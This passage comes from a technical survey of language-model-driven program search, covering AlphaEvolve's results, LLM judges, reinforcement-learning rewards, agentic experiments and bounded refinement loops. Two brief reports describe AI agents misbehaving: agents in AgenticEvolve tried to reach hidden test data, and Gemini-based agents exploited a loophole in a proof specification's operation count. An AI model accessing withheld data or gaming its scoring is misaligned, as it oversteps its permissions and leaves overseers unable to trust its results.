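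Some of ASRO's tours were slightly shorter than the best ones listed for TSPLIB, even though mathematicians have proved that the listed tours are optimal. Ke and colleagues take the shorter tours as a sign of highly competitive solutions, but the experiment probably used unrounded distances, while TSPLIB normally rounds them to whole numbers. Such an error affects both methods and is too small to change the comparison, but it shows how easily a score can measure something slightly different from the published standard.

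Ke and colleagues also acknowledge that the gap depends on the quality of the reference solution, because for many hard instances nobody can calculate the true optimum in a reasonable time. A generator can then score high or low partly because the reference solver did unusually well or badly on its instances.

### When the real score is expensive or missing

If a real test takes hours or requires a laboratory, a quick estimate can help to decide which candidates to test. MLREF, for instance, uses short training runs to compare reward functions. *Janus* (2026) evolves the estimators themselves as programs, alongside the candidates. A language model writes the structure of each estimator, such as an equation or a series of conditions, and the system fits the numerical constants to the real results collected so far. It can adjust the constants to new results without calling the model again.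 It also uses real results to choose which estimators to keep.

The selection effect also applies to estimators, because the candidate with the highest estimate among many is likely to be overrated. Scoring it again doesn't help, since the estimator returns the same wrong number. An estimator therefore needs real tests of the candidates it currently rates highest. A large set of old results is not enough if the search has moved on to a different kind of solution.

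*DUET* (2026) applies a similar idea to language model agents, improving the instructions for both a solver and the model that grades it. Most earlier systems of this type keep the grader fixed. If both can change, they need an outside standard, or they may just come to agree with each other. ECHO, a related system that the paper describes, uses an external measure of success both to train the solver and to assess the critic's feedback.

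Some tasks have no automatic measure of success. For these, *Duel-Evolve* (Karlekar, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses the language model that writes the candidates to compare them in pairs. Choosing the better of two answers is often easier than scoring each one reliably, and a series of comparisons can still guide the search. However, a model that doesn't recognize an error may make it when writing an answer and miss it when judging that answer.

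*Evolution without an Oracle* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses a stronger model, GPT-4o, to judge the work of a weaker one, GPT-4.1 nano. Its system, MADE, splits a request into specific requirements. For a chart, these might include being a scatter plot and having a title. The judge marks each requirement as met or not met, and the score is the fraction met. Yes-or-no decisions thus give a graded score, much like counting the satisfied clauses in MAX-SAT. The judge also explains what is wrong, and its comments guide the next version.

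On DevAI, a set of 55 software projects, three rounds of evolution with four candidates per round raised the share of requirements MADE met from 48.5% to 61.9%. GPT-Pilot, the best of the three existing systems compared, reached 39.9%, so MADE was ahead even before evolution. The share of projects completed in full fell from 3.64% to 1.82%, but that is a drop from two projects to one and could easily be luck. Still, meeting many more requirements didn't lead to more finished projects, so a user who needs working software might consider the fraction of requirements met the wrong score.

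The evidence from two other benchmarks is weaker because the judge also supplied the final scores. A search that repeatedly follows a judge's comments should raise that judge's scores, whether or not people would agree that the results are better. The average rose from 4.28 to 4.90 out of 5 for abstract reasoning and from 46.2 to 59.9 out of 100 for charts. For the charts, the judge at least had a reference image. Removing the judge's written comments and keeping only its score lowered the chart average to 54.3.

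Zhao and colleagues also tested the judge's consistency by repeating its ratings with more randomness in the model and with noise added to the charts. The agreement between single ratings was 0.90 and 0.93, where 1 is perfect, and the judge was less consistent about poor charts than about good ones. Averaging five or ten ratings raised the agreement to about 0.99, which suggests that random noise is manageable. But averaging can't remove a consistent preference, such as the bias towards longer answers that earlier studies have found in language models. Detecting that would require ratings from people or from an independent test.

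## Giving the model more to change, more feedback and further training

Even with a good scoring function, the early loops used the language model for a narrow task. In FunSearch, it wrote one function of 10 to 20 lines after seeing two earlier ones. It couldn't test a function before submitting it, and because its weights stayed fixed, it was no better at writing the millionth candidate than the first. Later systems have loosened each of these restrictions.

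### AlphaEvolve: from one function to whole files

A FunSearch user has to guess which function matters, and the search can't make an improvement that needs changes in two places. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, removes this limit. It can change hundreds of lines of code in any programming language (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, *AlphaEvolve*, 2025). The user adds comments to the code to mark the parts that may change, and the rest serves as the skeleton.

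The model usually returns edits instead of a complete program. Each edit contains a passage of the current code and its replacement, roughly like this:

```
find:     return adam(learning_rate)
replace:  return adamw(learning_rate, weight_decay=1e-4)
```

One answer can contain several such edits, so the model can add a setting in one place and use it in another.

AlphaEvolve's prompt also contains much more than FunSearch's. It includes several earlier programs with their scores, and it can include the output of running them, an explanation of the problem, equations or whole research papers. The model can also suggest instructions for future prompts, which AlphaEvolve evolves in a separate database. A fast model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, supplies many ideas, and the slower but stronger Gemini 2.0 Pro occasionally adds better ones.

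AlphaEvolve can optimise several scores at once. Novikov and colleagues found that this often improves results even when only one score matters. They suggest that programs that do well on different measures tend to work differently, so showing them together gives the model more varied material. The database combines islands with ideas from *MAP-Elites*, a method that sorts programs into cells by features such as complexity and keeps the best one in each cell.

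AlphaEvolve needs far fewer candidates than FunSearch, so it can use about 100 hours of computing time to score a single candidate. An evaluation cascade drops weak programs early. The smaller number of candidates can't be attributed to the search design alone, because AlphaEvolve also uses far stronger models.

Novikov and colleagues tested AlphaEvolve's design by removing one part at a time on two tasks, with three runs per version. On the first task, finding faster ways to multiply matrices, results got worse when they removed the evolution, the background information, the evolved instructions or the stronger model, and when they let AlphaEvolve change only one function instead of the whole file. On the second task, the kissing problem, removing the evolution or the background information also made results worse. The one-function version is the most direct evidence that larger edits help,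 since it used the same models. The tests don't show that every part is worth having on other problems, and in Gupta's later comparison the complete design of OpenEvolve did worse than simply editing the best program.

### Forty-eight multiplications

The usual method for multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices takes 4³ = 64 multiplications of numbers. In 1969, Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2 × 2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight, and applying it twice multiplies 4 × 4 matrices with 7² = 49. AlphaEvolve found a method that takes 48 for matrices of complex numbers, the first improvement of this kind in 56 years.

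The saving grows with the size of the matrices because the same method works when the entries are themselves matrices. For matrices with 4ᵏ rows and columns, it takes 48ᵏ multiplications instead of 49ᵏ, which is about 10% fewer at a size of 1,024. It saves nothing for real matrices, though, because it uses complex numbers even then, and multiplying two complex numbers takes at least three real multiplications.

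AlphaEvolve found this method indirectly, by evolving a program that searches for such methods. Each method of this type corresponds to a way of writing a particular three-dimensional table of numbers, or *tensor*, as a sum of simple terms, with one multiplication per term. The evolved program looks for short sums by gradient descent. Its score was the smallest number of terms it found for each matrix size, together with the share of random starting points that reached that number. The share makes the score more informative, because it ranks a program that succeeds half the time above one that succeeds once in a hundred attempts.

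The best program came from 15 successive changes. They added random noise to help exploration, penalised entries that were far from a whole or half number, and altered the optimiser and the starting values. They spanned several parts of the file, so a search limited to one function could not have made them all. The evolved programs also improved the best known counts for 13 sizes besides 4 × 4. For a 3 × 4 matrix times a 4 × 7 matrix, for instance, the count fell from 66 to 63.

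For very large matrices, other methods are much faster. Using the 48-multiplication method repeatedly takes about n^2.79 operations for n × n matrices, while theorists had already lowered the exponent to about 2.37. In November 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that the best possible exponent is exactly 9/4, as Andreas Maier (2026) describes in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*. That result is about how the number of operations grows as matrices become very large, and it doesn't determine how many multiplications a 4 × 4 product needs.

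AlphaEvolve's first paper also covered more than 50 mathematical problems. The system matched the best known construction in about 75% of cases and improved on it in about 20%. Some of those records have since been beaten, including the circle packing and the Fourier bound discussed earlier.

### Savings in Google's data centres

The results in computer systems are easier to value, because a small gain on a large system saves a lot of money. Borg, the software that assigns jobs to machines in Google's data centres, solves a version of online bin packing in which each bin has two capacities, processor time and memory. If a machine runs out of one, it can't use what remains of the other.

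AlphaEvolve started from the rule that Google was already using. If a job would take a fraction c of a machine's free processor capacity and a fraction m of its free memory, the evolved rule gives the machine the score

−(c + m + m/c + c/m)

and prefers the highest score. The last two terms are smallest when c and m are equal, so the rule favours machines whose free resources match the job's proportions. The first two favour machines with plenty of room. Suppose a job needs 2 processors and 4 GB of memory:

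| Free on the machine | c | m | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 processors, 16 GB | 0.25 | 0.25 | −2.50 |
| 4 processors, 8 GB | 0.50 | 0.50 | −3.00 |
| 4 processors, 32 GB | 0.50 | 0.125 | −4.88 |

The third machine comes last because the job would leave it with 28 GB of memory but only two processors. The published code calls c and m "residuals", which suggests the share left over, but they are the share used. As with EoH's thoughts, nothing in the search favoured correcting a misleading name.

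Novikov and colleagues scored candidates in a simulator based on past workloads, tested the best rule on recent workloads that the search had not seen, and then deployed it across all of Google's data centres. Measurements after deployment showed that it recovers 0.7% of the company's computing capacity on average. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports that the rule had been in use for more than a year by May 2025. This is stronger evidence than most benchmark results because the gain persisted in real use. The rule is also safe to try because it only ranks machines that Borg has already found able to run the job.

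In another case, AlphaEvolve sped up a routine that multiplies large matrices during the training of Gemini. The routine cuts each matrix into tiles, and the best tile size depends on the hardware and the shape of the matrix. AlphaEvolve searched for a rule to choose the size, timing candidate rules on real chips with half of the collected matrix shapes and keeping the rest for testing. The evolved rule made the routine 23% faster on average than the rule experts had written, and it shortened Gemini's training by 1%. The search took days, whereas engineers had previously needed several months for such work. Judging from the two percentages, the routine probably accounted for only about 5% of training time, which limits how much any faster version could save.

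AlphaEvolve also made an attention routine, another core part of such models, 32% faster by editing code that a compiler had already optimised. The loop checked each candidate on random inputs, and experts then confirmed that the final version was correct for all possible inputs. AlphaEvolve also simplified a chip circuit, but this had limited value because other tools found the same improvement later in the design process.

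### Commercial release and open versions

Google made AlphaEvolve generally available to its cloud customers on 9 July 2026. A customer supplies a starting program and a scoring function, runs the candidates on its own computers and sends back the scores. Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius (2026), in *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud*, collect customers' accounts, some of which include the number of candidates:

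| Customer | Task | Search | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Klarna | Training a large machine learning model | Nearly 6,000 candidates in three weeks | Twice the throughput and a better model |
| Coolblue | Forecasting demand over 28 days | 200 iterations | Forecast error more than 5% lower |
| Old Dominion University | Modelling death rates in ageing | About 500 evaluations | Main model's score 19% higher |

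Klarna's search averaged one candidate every five minutes. These budgets are much closer to EoH's 2,000 than to FunSearch's million. But the accounts are from satisfied customers and appear on the seller's own page, and they don't compare AlphaEvolve with repeated sampling or with engineers given the same time.

They also leave out the time spent preparing the problem. Georgiev and colleagues usually needed only a few hours, but *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using AlphaEvolve, describes experts who spent many months discovering which constraints and scores led to valid solutions. A commentator in InfoQ (2026) likewise attributes most of the published results to well-designed search environments, which get less attention than the language models.

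Developers outside Google soon built similar open-source systems, including OpenEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and DeepEvolve. *CodeEvolve* (2025) introduces another, which matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks. With equal budgets, it also beat OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve on six of nine problems.

### Training the model during the search

Some newer systems use the scores to train the model during the search instead of keeping its weights fixed. This requires a model whose weights the researchers can change, which rules out most of the strongest commercial models.

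The simplest training signal would be the candidate's score, but it can teach the wrong lesson. Many of these systems use *GRPO* (group relative policy optimisation), which compares several answers to the same prompt. If answer i gets reward rᵢ, its *advantage* is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose a prompt contains a parent program with a score of 90, and the model returns four answers: two copies of the parent, a weaker program based on a new idea, and an improvement on the parent. The table shows what each answer would receive if the reward were the raw score, and if it were based on usefulness to the search.

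| Answer | Score | Advantage from score | Usefulness reward | Advantage from usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two copies of the parent | 90 each | +0.43 each | 0 each | −0.71 each |
| New but weaker idea | 70 | −1.49 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Real improvement | 92 | +0.63 | 0.6 | +1.41 |

When the reward is the raw score, the model gets almost as much for copying a good parent as for improving it, so it learns to avoid new ideas. The usefulness rewards here are made up, but they follow the approach in *From Search to Signal* (Yuan, Zhou and Tang, 2026).

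Training on raw scores also favours a good average, while a search needs only one excellent candidate. A model that always scores 80 has a better average than one that scores 60 on nine attempts out of ten and 100 on the other, but the second is more useful for search. TTT-Discover addresses this by giving exponentially more weight to high rewards.

EvoTune, an early system of this kind, trains the model on pairs of candidates from the search, with one candidate in each pair preferred to the other. ThetaEvolve combines program search with reinforcement learning. CALM evolves heuristics and trains the model with GRPO. It compares each candidate with the best parent in the prompt that produced it, so a copy of a strong parent does not count as an improvement.

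Yuan and colleagues argue that a program can beat its parent without helping the search. CALM stores a new program only if its score differs from the scores of all stored programs. A program that improves on a weak parent is therefore rejected if a stored program already has the same score. The rule also allows CALM to store a program that is worse than its parents, which can later contribute an unusual idea.

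Their method, *search-value credit*, keeps CALM's search and training procedure but changes the reward to

r = v · a · w

Here v is 1 if the program is valid and a is 1 if the search stores it; each is 0 otherwise. The weight w estimates how likely the program is to become a parent. To calculate it, the system adds the candidate to a copy of the store and applies the usual rules for choosing parents. These rules favour the ten best programs, but the system sometimes picks the second parent for a crossover because its idea is different, so weaker programs can also earn credit. The calculation needs no extra test runs.

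The weight also gives the model more to learn from. If every answer in a group is stored and earns a reward of 1, all the advantages are zero and the group provides no training signal. Yuan and colleagues recalculated the rewards for the same recorded groups and found that this happened less often with the full method than when they rewarded storage alone.

They compared six versions of the system, including one without training, on four tasks with seven runs each. The version trained with search-value credit had the best average result on three: the travelling salesman problem, vehicle routing and online bin packing. Given identical prompts and parents on the two routing tasks, the model trained with search-value credit also beat the best parent more often than the model trained with CALM's reward.

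The advantage over other training rewards is less certain. Search-value credit had better averages on all four tasks than the one version, of six, with a reward based on TTT-Discover's exponential weighting, but the 95% interval for each difference included zero. In the test with identical prompts, the exponential reward produced improvements more often, so it is unclear whether rewarding future usefulness is better than simply emphasising the highest results. Novikov and colleagues noted in 2025 that the benefits of such training were still unproven at AlphaEvolve's scale, and these experiments used much simpler problems.

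### An agent that runs its own experiments

Eureka's reports on training showed that more detailed feedback can help, but people decided in advance what the reports would contain. In *AgenticEvolve* (Peng, Lan and colleagues, 2026), the model chooses what information to collect and writes code to collect it. A language model agent runs each of three islands. Each agent keeps one conversation throughout the search, edits the program, chooses which earlier programs to build on, and can run up to ten experiments before it submits a candidate for scoring.

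To isolate the value of the experiments, Peng and colleagues also ran a version that was identical except that it had no tool for running them. In both versions, the three agents submitted 90 candidates in total. OpenEvolve, which generates each candidate with a single request, had 180 iterations. The table gives the average percentage of excess bins over five runs on online bin packing, with the cost per run in brackets.

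| Language model | With experiments | Without experiments | OpenEvolve |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 3.42 ($1.08) | 5.54 ($0.42) | 5.74 ($3.06) |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 4.46 ($4.48) | 6.30 ($0.56) | 5.54 ($0.69) |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 3.70 ($3.69) | 5.98 ($0.34) | 6.13 ($1.10) |

Experiments improved the result with every model. Without them, AgenticEvolve was not statistically significantly better than OpenEvolve, so the long conversation and the freedom to choose parents apparently weren't enough. The improvement also carried over to the OR1 lists, where the rules averaged between 2.9% and 4.1% excess bins, depending on the model, compared with 5.3% for FunSearch's published rule. On a second task, scheduling jobs in a workshop, experiments reduced delays by 8 to 16 percentage points relative to a standard rule.

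One agent's first submission shows how the experiments helped. The agent generated 400 lists of items and found that 58% of best fit's wasted space was in gaps of less than 20 units, which are too small for any item. It then estimated U(L), the space that a bin with L units free will probably waste in the end. Below 20 units, all of the space is wasted, so U(L) = L. For larger gaps, the expected waste soon drops to between 7 and 11 units, because later items usually fill most of the space. The agent's rule puts an item of size s where it reduces the expected waste most, by maximising

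U(L) − U(L − s)

In the earlier example, an item of size 50 arrives when two bins have 62 and 80 units free. If the expected waste of a large gap is 9, the first bin scores 9 − 12 = −3 and the second scores 9 − 9 = 0, so the item goes into the second. A bin left with only five free units would score 9 − 5 = 4 and beat both. The formula reproduces the main strategy of FunSearch's rule, which is to choose either a tight fit or plenty of room, and explains why it works. After fine-tuning on the agent's own lists, the rule cut the excess from 6.55% to 5.39% in a single submission.

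Counting only submissions makes AgenticEvolve look cheaper than it is, because the agent may run ten experiments for each submission. It cost several times as much as the version without experiments. At equal cost, it still did better on bin packing with all three models, but on the workshop task the version without experiments was ahead early on. Peng and colleagues did not test whether that version could catch up with the same total budget.

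Experiments also saved money in another test, where the systems had to recover 12 scientific equations from data. AgenticEvolve found the right structure for 11 equations for a total of $6.54, while the version without experiments found six for $12.12. LLM-SR, which uses a FunSearch-style loop, found three for $111. One equation described a population with a periodic influence, and the standard fitting procedure kept settling on the wrong frequency. The agents scanned a range of frequencies and wrote the best one into the program. Two of the three agents submitted the correct equation on their first attempt, whereas the version without experiments needed 107 submissions on one island to find the frequency by trial and error. However, each system had only one run per equation, and the agents could calculate most of the score themselves because they could see the training data.

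All three language models were small and fast, so stronger models may benefit less, or may design better experiments. The approach also depends on tests that take little compute. An agent can generate 400 packing lists in moments, but if every useful experiment required training a robot, running ten per candidate would add to the training that is already Eureka's main use of compute. Letting agents run code also creates a security problem. Some tried to reach the hidden test data, though an audit of the final runs found that none succeeded.

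### Agent teams with machine-checked proofs

Some quantum programs can't be tested by running them. Quantum computers store information in *qubits*, and each additional qubit roughly doubles the memory an ordinary computer needs to simulate a general program exactly. Programs for useful scientific problems may need thousands of qubits, and no quantum computer can run them yet.

One solution is to search only for parts that an ordinary computer can check. Gu, Kemeny and colleagues did this in *Discovering state-of-the-art quantum circuits with large language models* (2026), using an evolutionary loop and an independent evaluator. On seven of eight tasks, their circuits for ordinary calculations, such as arithmetic, used fewer qubits and fewer resource-intensive operations than the best earlier circuits. On the eighth, the search found a new design for a calculation in number theory.

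*Discovering formally verified quantum programs with AI* (Shirobokov, Jaderberg and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind replaced test runs with proofs. Researchers write a specification in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. It states what the program must do and how to count the resources it uses, but leaves gaps for the program and the proofs. Teams of agents based on Gemini 4 Carbon fill the gaps, and a separate verifier checks that they have proved the original statements without changing them. A program that passes is correct for every input the specification covers, and its proven resource use serves as its score.

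The measure of resource use is usually the number of qubits multiplied by the number of *T gates*, a type of operation that is demanding to run on error-corrected quantum computers. The table compares the new programs with the best earlier ones.

| Problem | Earlier cost | New cost | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing arcsin | more than 1.08 × 10⁸ | 3.70 × 10⁵ | more than 290-fold |
| How fusion fuel slows an alpha particle | 5.42 × 10¹⁵ | 4.59 × 10¹⁴ | 11.8-fold |
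| A light-driven chemical reaction | 4.98 × 10¹⁵ | 6.06 × 10¹⁴ | 8.2-fold |
| Energy levels of a drug-processing enzyme | 1.09 × 10¹² | 4.37 × 10¹¹ | 2.5-fold |

The largest reduction, for arcsin, depended least on proofs. The agents first limited themselves to circuits that an ordinary computer can test in seconds, which cut the cost to 4.15 × 10⁵, about 1/260 of the earlier figure. Lifting the restriction and using proofs cut it by a further 11%. The other three programs are far too large to test, so proofs were essential.

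In the fusion problem, the number of steps depends on the strongest interaction the program must allow for. The earlier program allowed for physically impossible states with many electrons in the same place. The agents switched to a grid of positions, where at most two electrons can share a point, and found a way to stop impossible states from determining the number of steps. This cut the number of steps 12.8-fold but made each step require 1.42 times as much computation. The new program also needs 4,338 qubits instead of 5,650. Together, these changes give a reduction of about 11.7-fold (12.8 / 1.42 × 5,650 / 4,338), which accounts for nearly all of the gain.

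The teams have no fixed population or selection rule. They share verified programs, partial proofs and failed ideas through a wiki, and discuss unproven proposals at scheduled conferences. The verifier checks every proof, so one team can build on another's work without reviewing it by hand. Shirobokov and colleagues traced each improvement in the three scientific problems to its source and attributed 61% of the reduction to ideas from within a team, 24% to conferences and 15% to the wiki. The share from other teams ranged from 13% for the fusion problem to 63% for the enzyme. The researchers did not run isolated teams with the same total budget, so it is unclear how much worse the teams would have done alone.

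Proofs also don't remove the need for a good specification. Some agents lowered their operation counts by exploiting a loophole in how the specification counted operations, which the researchers had to close. In the chemical problem, the specification requires the program to handle physically impossible states, to match the earlier work. That rules out reductions like those in the fusion problem, however well the agents search. The programs also still need far more operations than early hardware can run. The new fusion program needs about 100 billion T gates per run, while researchers expect the first error-corrected machines to manage roughly a million operations.

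## Generating once and refining a fixed number of times

Most code that language models write never goes through a search. A programmer asks for a function, runs it, pastes any error message back into the chat, and stops as soon as the function works. *Bounded refinement* automates this routine. The system revises one candidate a small, fixed number of times on feedback and keeps no population:

```
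candidate = language_model(task)
repeat up to R times:
    report = run(candidate, tests)
    if report shows no failure: return candidate
    candidate = language_model(task, candidate, report)
return candidate if it passes the tests, otherwise give up
```

*ContextEvolve* (2026), a paper on speeding up systems code, defines single generation and evolutionary search side by side. If M is the model and D the task description, the model draws each program c as follows:

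Single generation: c ~ M(· | D)

Evolutionary search: cₜ ~ M(· | D, Φ(Hₜ))

Here Hₜ is the list of all earlier programs with their scores, and Φ condenses it to fit into a prompt. Bounded refinement lies in between. The model sees only its latest program and the report e on that program, and t can't exceed R:

Bounded refinement: cₜ ~ M(· | D, cₜ₋₁, eₜ₋₁)

| | Bounded refinement | Evolutionary search |
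|---|---|---|
| Feedback needed | Pass or fail, with an error message | A graded score for every candidate |
| Population | None | Often 10 to 20 programs, sometimes thousands |
| Selection | Accept or reject the current program | Compare rival programs by score |
| Cost | Usually fewer than ten calls to the model | From 80 candidates (Eureka) to a million (FunSearch) |
| Stopping rule | The first pass, or the limit R | The end of the sample budget |
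| What the result can claim | It passed these tests | It scored best among the candidates tried |

### Repairs raise validity

Suppose that 60% of first attempts run and that each repair succeeds half the time. After R repairs, the share of working programs is

1 − 0.4 × 0.5ᴿ

which gives 80% after one repair, 90% after two and 95% after three. Three repairs take at most four calls to the model, and the average is only 1 + 0.4 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 1.7. A fourth repair would add just 2.5 percentage points, which is why the limit can be low. In practice the returns probably shrink faster, because the programs that still fail after three repairs tend to be the hard ones.

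Repairing errors doesn't improve the idea behind a program. If the first attempt at a packing rule is best fit with a misspelled variable, the repaired program is still best fit. Every packing rule that runs passes the test, so the error reports contain no information about how many bins it wastes. If one working program in 1,000 contains a much better idea, allowing three repairs raises the chance that a single request produces it from 0.06% to 0.095%. A thousand independent samples with no repairs have a 45% chance, but they require 1,000 calls instead of an average of 1.7.

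A test at Salesforce shows the same pattern. Its system *CodeEvolve* (not the open-source system of the same name described earlier) extends OpenEvolve to business software. The researchers ran four versions of it for 20 iterations each, adding one feature at a time:

| Version | Working programs out of 20 | Average score | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenEvolve | 7.9 | 0.6505 | 0.9415 |
| Keeps only working programs | 9.8 | 0.8521 | 0.9419 |
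| Better prompts and sampling | 13.6 | 0.8725 | 0.9470 |
| Repairs failed programs | 19.5 | 0.8977 | 0.9495 |

The repair step produced 43% more working programs but raised the best score by only 0.0025. The score had little room to rise, since its components can't exceed 1, so the test may understate how much repairs can improve quality.

Even with graded feedback, a model that revises its own work mostly stays with the same approach. In *ReVEL* (Van, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), a model revises packing and routing heuristics over several turns and decides each time whether to explore or refine. Of the 180 revisions the researchers classified, 89 rewrote the scoring logic and 75 changed only numbers. The other 16, or 9%, switched to a different family of algorithms.

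Feedback about quality can still improve a heuristic without a long search. Karimi and colleagues point out that people usually judge ordinary programs as right or wrong, while a heuristic can be better or worse depending on the inputs. They asked a model to improve Microsoft's traffic rule in a single step, using four kinds of prompt and taking the best of ten answers for each. One prompt just asked for an improvement. Another added inputs on which the rule did badly, and a third also showed where the rule's decisions differed from the optimal ones. The last gave the model a short suggestion derived from all this material.

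The suggestions worked best. Karimi and colleagues think the raw inputs and explanations made the prompts too long for the model to use well. So a refinement loop can improve an idea if someone diagnoses what is wrong with it, which a plain error message doesn't do.

### Borderline cases

Most real systems can be classified by whether the model sees a report on its earlier attempt and whether a score is used to choose between candidates.

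| Procedure | Model sees a report | Score decides between rivals | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| One program, up to three repairs | Yes | No | Bounded refinement |
| Best of 16 samples, no revision | No | Yes | Repeated sampling |
| Eureka's five rounds | Yes | Yes | Small search |
| Repairs inside a population search | Yes | Yes | Search |
| An agent that edits and tests for hours | Yes | Depends on the agent | Open-ended refinement or search |

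Eureka selects one reward function by score from 16 candidates in each round, so it is not bounded refinement, though it resembles it in running a fixed number of rounds and carrying only one reward function forward. If it generated only one reward function per round, as in the experiment with human comments, it would be bounded refinement.

In a population search, a limit on repairs applies to each candidate, not the whole run. Salesforce's system repairs a program before it enters the population, and the search continues. ReVEL gives each group of heuristics a fixed number of revision turns, then merges the results with the old population and keeps the best.

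An agent that runs for hours is harder to classify. If it keeps editing one version, it is refining without a limit. If it saves several versions, compares their scores and returns to the best, it is running a search, even though nobody wrote a selection rule. AgenticEvolve's agents did this when they chose which earlier programs to build on. The only way to tell which of the two an agent did is to read the record of what it ran.

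### Programs and heuristics for planning

Planning means finding a series of actions that leads from a starting situation to a goal. It suits bounded refinement because software can check exactly whether a plan works.

In *Generalized Planning in PDDL Domains with Pretrained Large Language Models* (Silver, Dan and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4 writes a Python program that should produce a plan for any task in a given domain, such as delivering any number of parcels. PDDL is a standard language for describing the possible actions and the goal. The system runs the program on a few training tasks and, if the program fails, prompts GPT-4 again with one of four types of feedback.

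Silver and colleagues compared this method with four reduced versions of it and four other methods on seven domains. They conclude that the automated debugging is very important. Asking GPT-4 to describe a strategy before writing the code helped in some cases but not others.

Two training tasks were often enough for the planning program to work on new ones, because a wrong program usually fails outright and a couple of tasks can expose it. Scoring a packing rule takes far more data, because a mediocre rule is only a few per cent worse than a good one.

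Debugging the code doesn't help if the strategy behind it is wrong. Stein, Hodel and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Generalized Planning with LLMs through Strategy Refinement and Reflection*, therefore have the model write its strategy as pseudocode first. Their system finds and corrects errors in the pseudocode before generating any Python. If the finished program fails, the model must also identify the cause before trying to fix it. In the best set-up, the programs solved an average of 82% of the tasks across 17 domains. The number of refinements is still limited, but they correct the strategy as well as the code. This is possible because a planning strategy, unlike a packing strategy, is either right or wrong for a given task.

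A language model can also write a heuristic for an existing planner, which is a function that estimates how far a situation is from the goal. In *Classical Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) use repeated sampling to get a small pool of these functions in Python from a model, then pick one without revising any.

*Successor-Generator Planning with LLM-generated Heuristics* (2025) uses heuristics written in Rust to guide *greedy best-first search*, which always continues from the situation that seems closest to the goal. The resulting planner matched the best planners for numerical problems in many cases. It doesn't call the model while planning, so one heuristic can serve thousands of tasks. A bad heuristic makes the planner slow but can't make it return an invalid plan, because the fixed part of the planner guarantees validity, as FunSearch's skeleton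 does.

These heuristics differ in quality, just as packing rules do, yet a few samples can produce a good one. A likely reason is that the description of a planning domain already contains all the rules that matter. The best packing rule, by contrast, depends on the sizes of the items, and a one-sentence task description gives little information about them.

### Three queries for a reward function

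Reward functions are a harder test, because a reward function that runs without errors can still be useless for training. *A Large Language Model-Driven Reward Design Framework via Dynamic Feedback* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2024) presents CARD, in which GPT-4 writes one reward function and revises it twice.

After training a robot on the first reward, CARD compiles a report without calling the language model. The report contains the kind of training figures that Eureka reports, plus the rewards the robot received at various points in its best and worst attempts.

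CARD then checks each revised reward before it trains on it. It recalculates the rewards for attempts that it recorded earlier, some of which succeeded. The reward should rank every success above every failure:

lowest average reward per step among the successes > highest among the failures

The average per step matters because a successful attempt ends early. A success that earns 0.9 points per step for 100 steps collects 90 points, while a failure that earns 0.3 per step for 500 steps collects 150. In practice, Sun and colleagues set the threshold at 0.8 instead of requiring a perfect ranking. If the reward falls below the threshold, CARD skips the training run and shows the model how the reward ranked the old attempts.

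This check takes almost no computation, but it needs at least one success to compare with the failures. A reward can also rank the old attempts correctly and still have a loophole that only a newly trained robot would exploit.

Sun and colleagues compared CARD with Eureka, L2R and Text2Reward. Text2Reward generates a complete reward function with a single query. People can then suggest improvements, but the figures here are for the version without their suggestions.

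| Method | Queries | Tokens | Reward code that failed to run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text2Reward | 1 | 1,724 | 48% |
| L2R | 2 | 2,311 | 6% |
| CARD | 3 | 14,182 | 12% |
| Eureka | 96 | 662,883 | 17% |

L2R's code rarely fails because the model only has to choose settings for ready-made functions. Text2Reward's code often used undefined variables or ignored the required format. When CARD's code fails, the system discards it and queries the model again, so a run sometimes needs more than three queries. Sun and colleagues chose not to send the error message back because the model might change the reward's logic while fixing the error.

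The comparison with CARD ran Eureka for an initial round and five rounds of improvement, or 96 queries, whereas the original Eureka has five rounds in total, or 80 queries. Scaled down to 80 queries, Eureka's token use would be about 550,000, still roughly 39 times CARD's. CARD also does much less training, because it trains on at most three rewards.

CARD did as well as or better than the other automated methods on all 12 test tasks, such as opening a drawer, pressing a handle or picking up a cube. It matched or beat the expert-written rewards on ten and clearly beat them on three. Sun and colleagues did not test CARD on the two-handed tasks on which Eureka needed several rounds, so the result doesn't show that Eureka's search is unnecessary for those tasks.

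The experiments also show that, without selection, a later revision can replace a better one. A third revision helped on two of the harder tasks, unlocking a door and sweeping an object into a hole. On two others, pressing a handle from the side and turning a tap, it made the results considerably worse. Returning the best version instead of the latest would have prevented this without extra computation, since the system had already trained on both versions.

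With a limit of two revisions, one unhelpful revision also uses up half of them. In the door task, the model first added a reward for rotating the lock, which had no effect. Its second revision replaced this term with a 10-point bonus for completing the task, and the success rate rose sharply. If the limit had been one revision, CARD would have returned a reward no better than the original.

### Repair or a fresh attempt

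When a program fails, the system can repair it or start again. In the worked example, starting again is better. Each fresh sample has a 60% chance of working, so four samples produce at least one working program with probability 1 − 0.4⁴ = 97.4%, compared with 95% for one attempt and three repairs.

That calculation assumes that all tasks are equally hard. Suppose instead that the model succeeds 90% of the time on half the tasks and 30% of the time on the rest. The average is still 60%, but most failures now come from the hard tasks. The chance that a fresh sample succeeds after a failure is

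(0.05 × 0.9 + 0.35 × 0.3) / 0.4 = 37.5%

and four fresh samples succeed on only 88% of tasks. A repair that works half the time is now the better choice. The right comparison is therefore between repairs and fresh samples on tasks where the first attempt has already failed, and it should also count tokens, because a repair prompt includes the old program and the error report.

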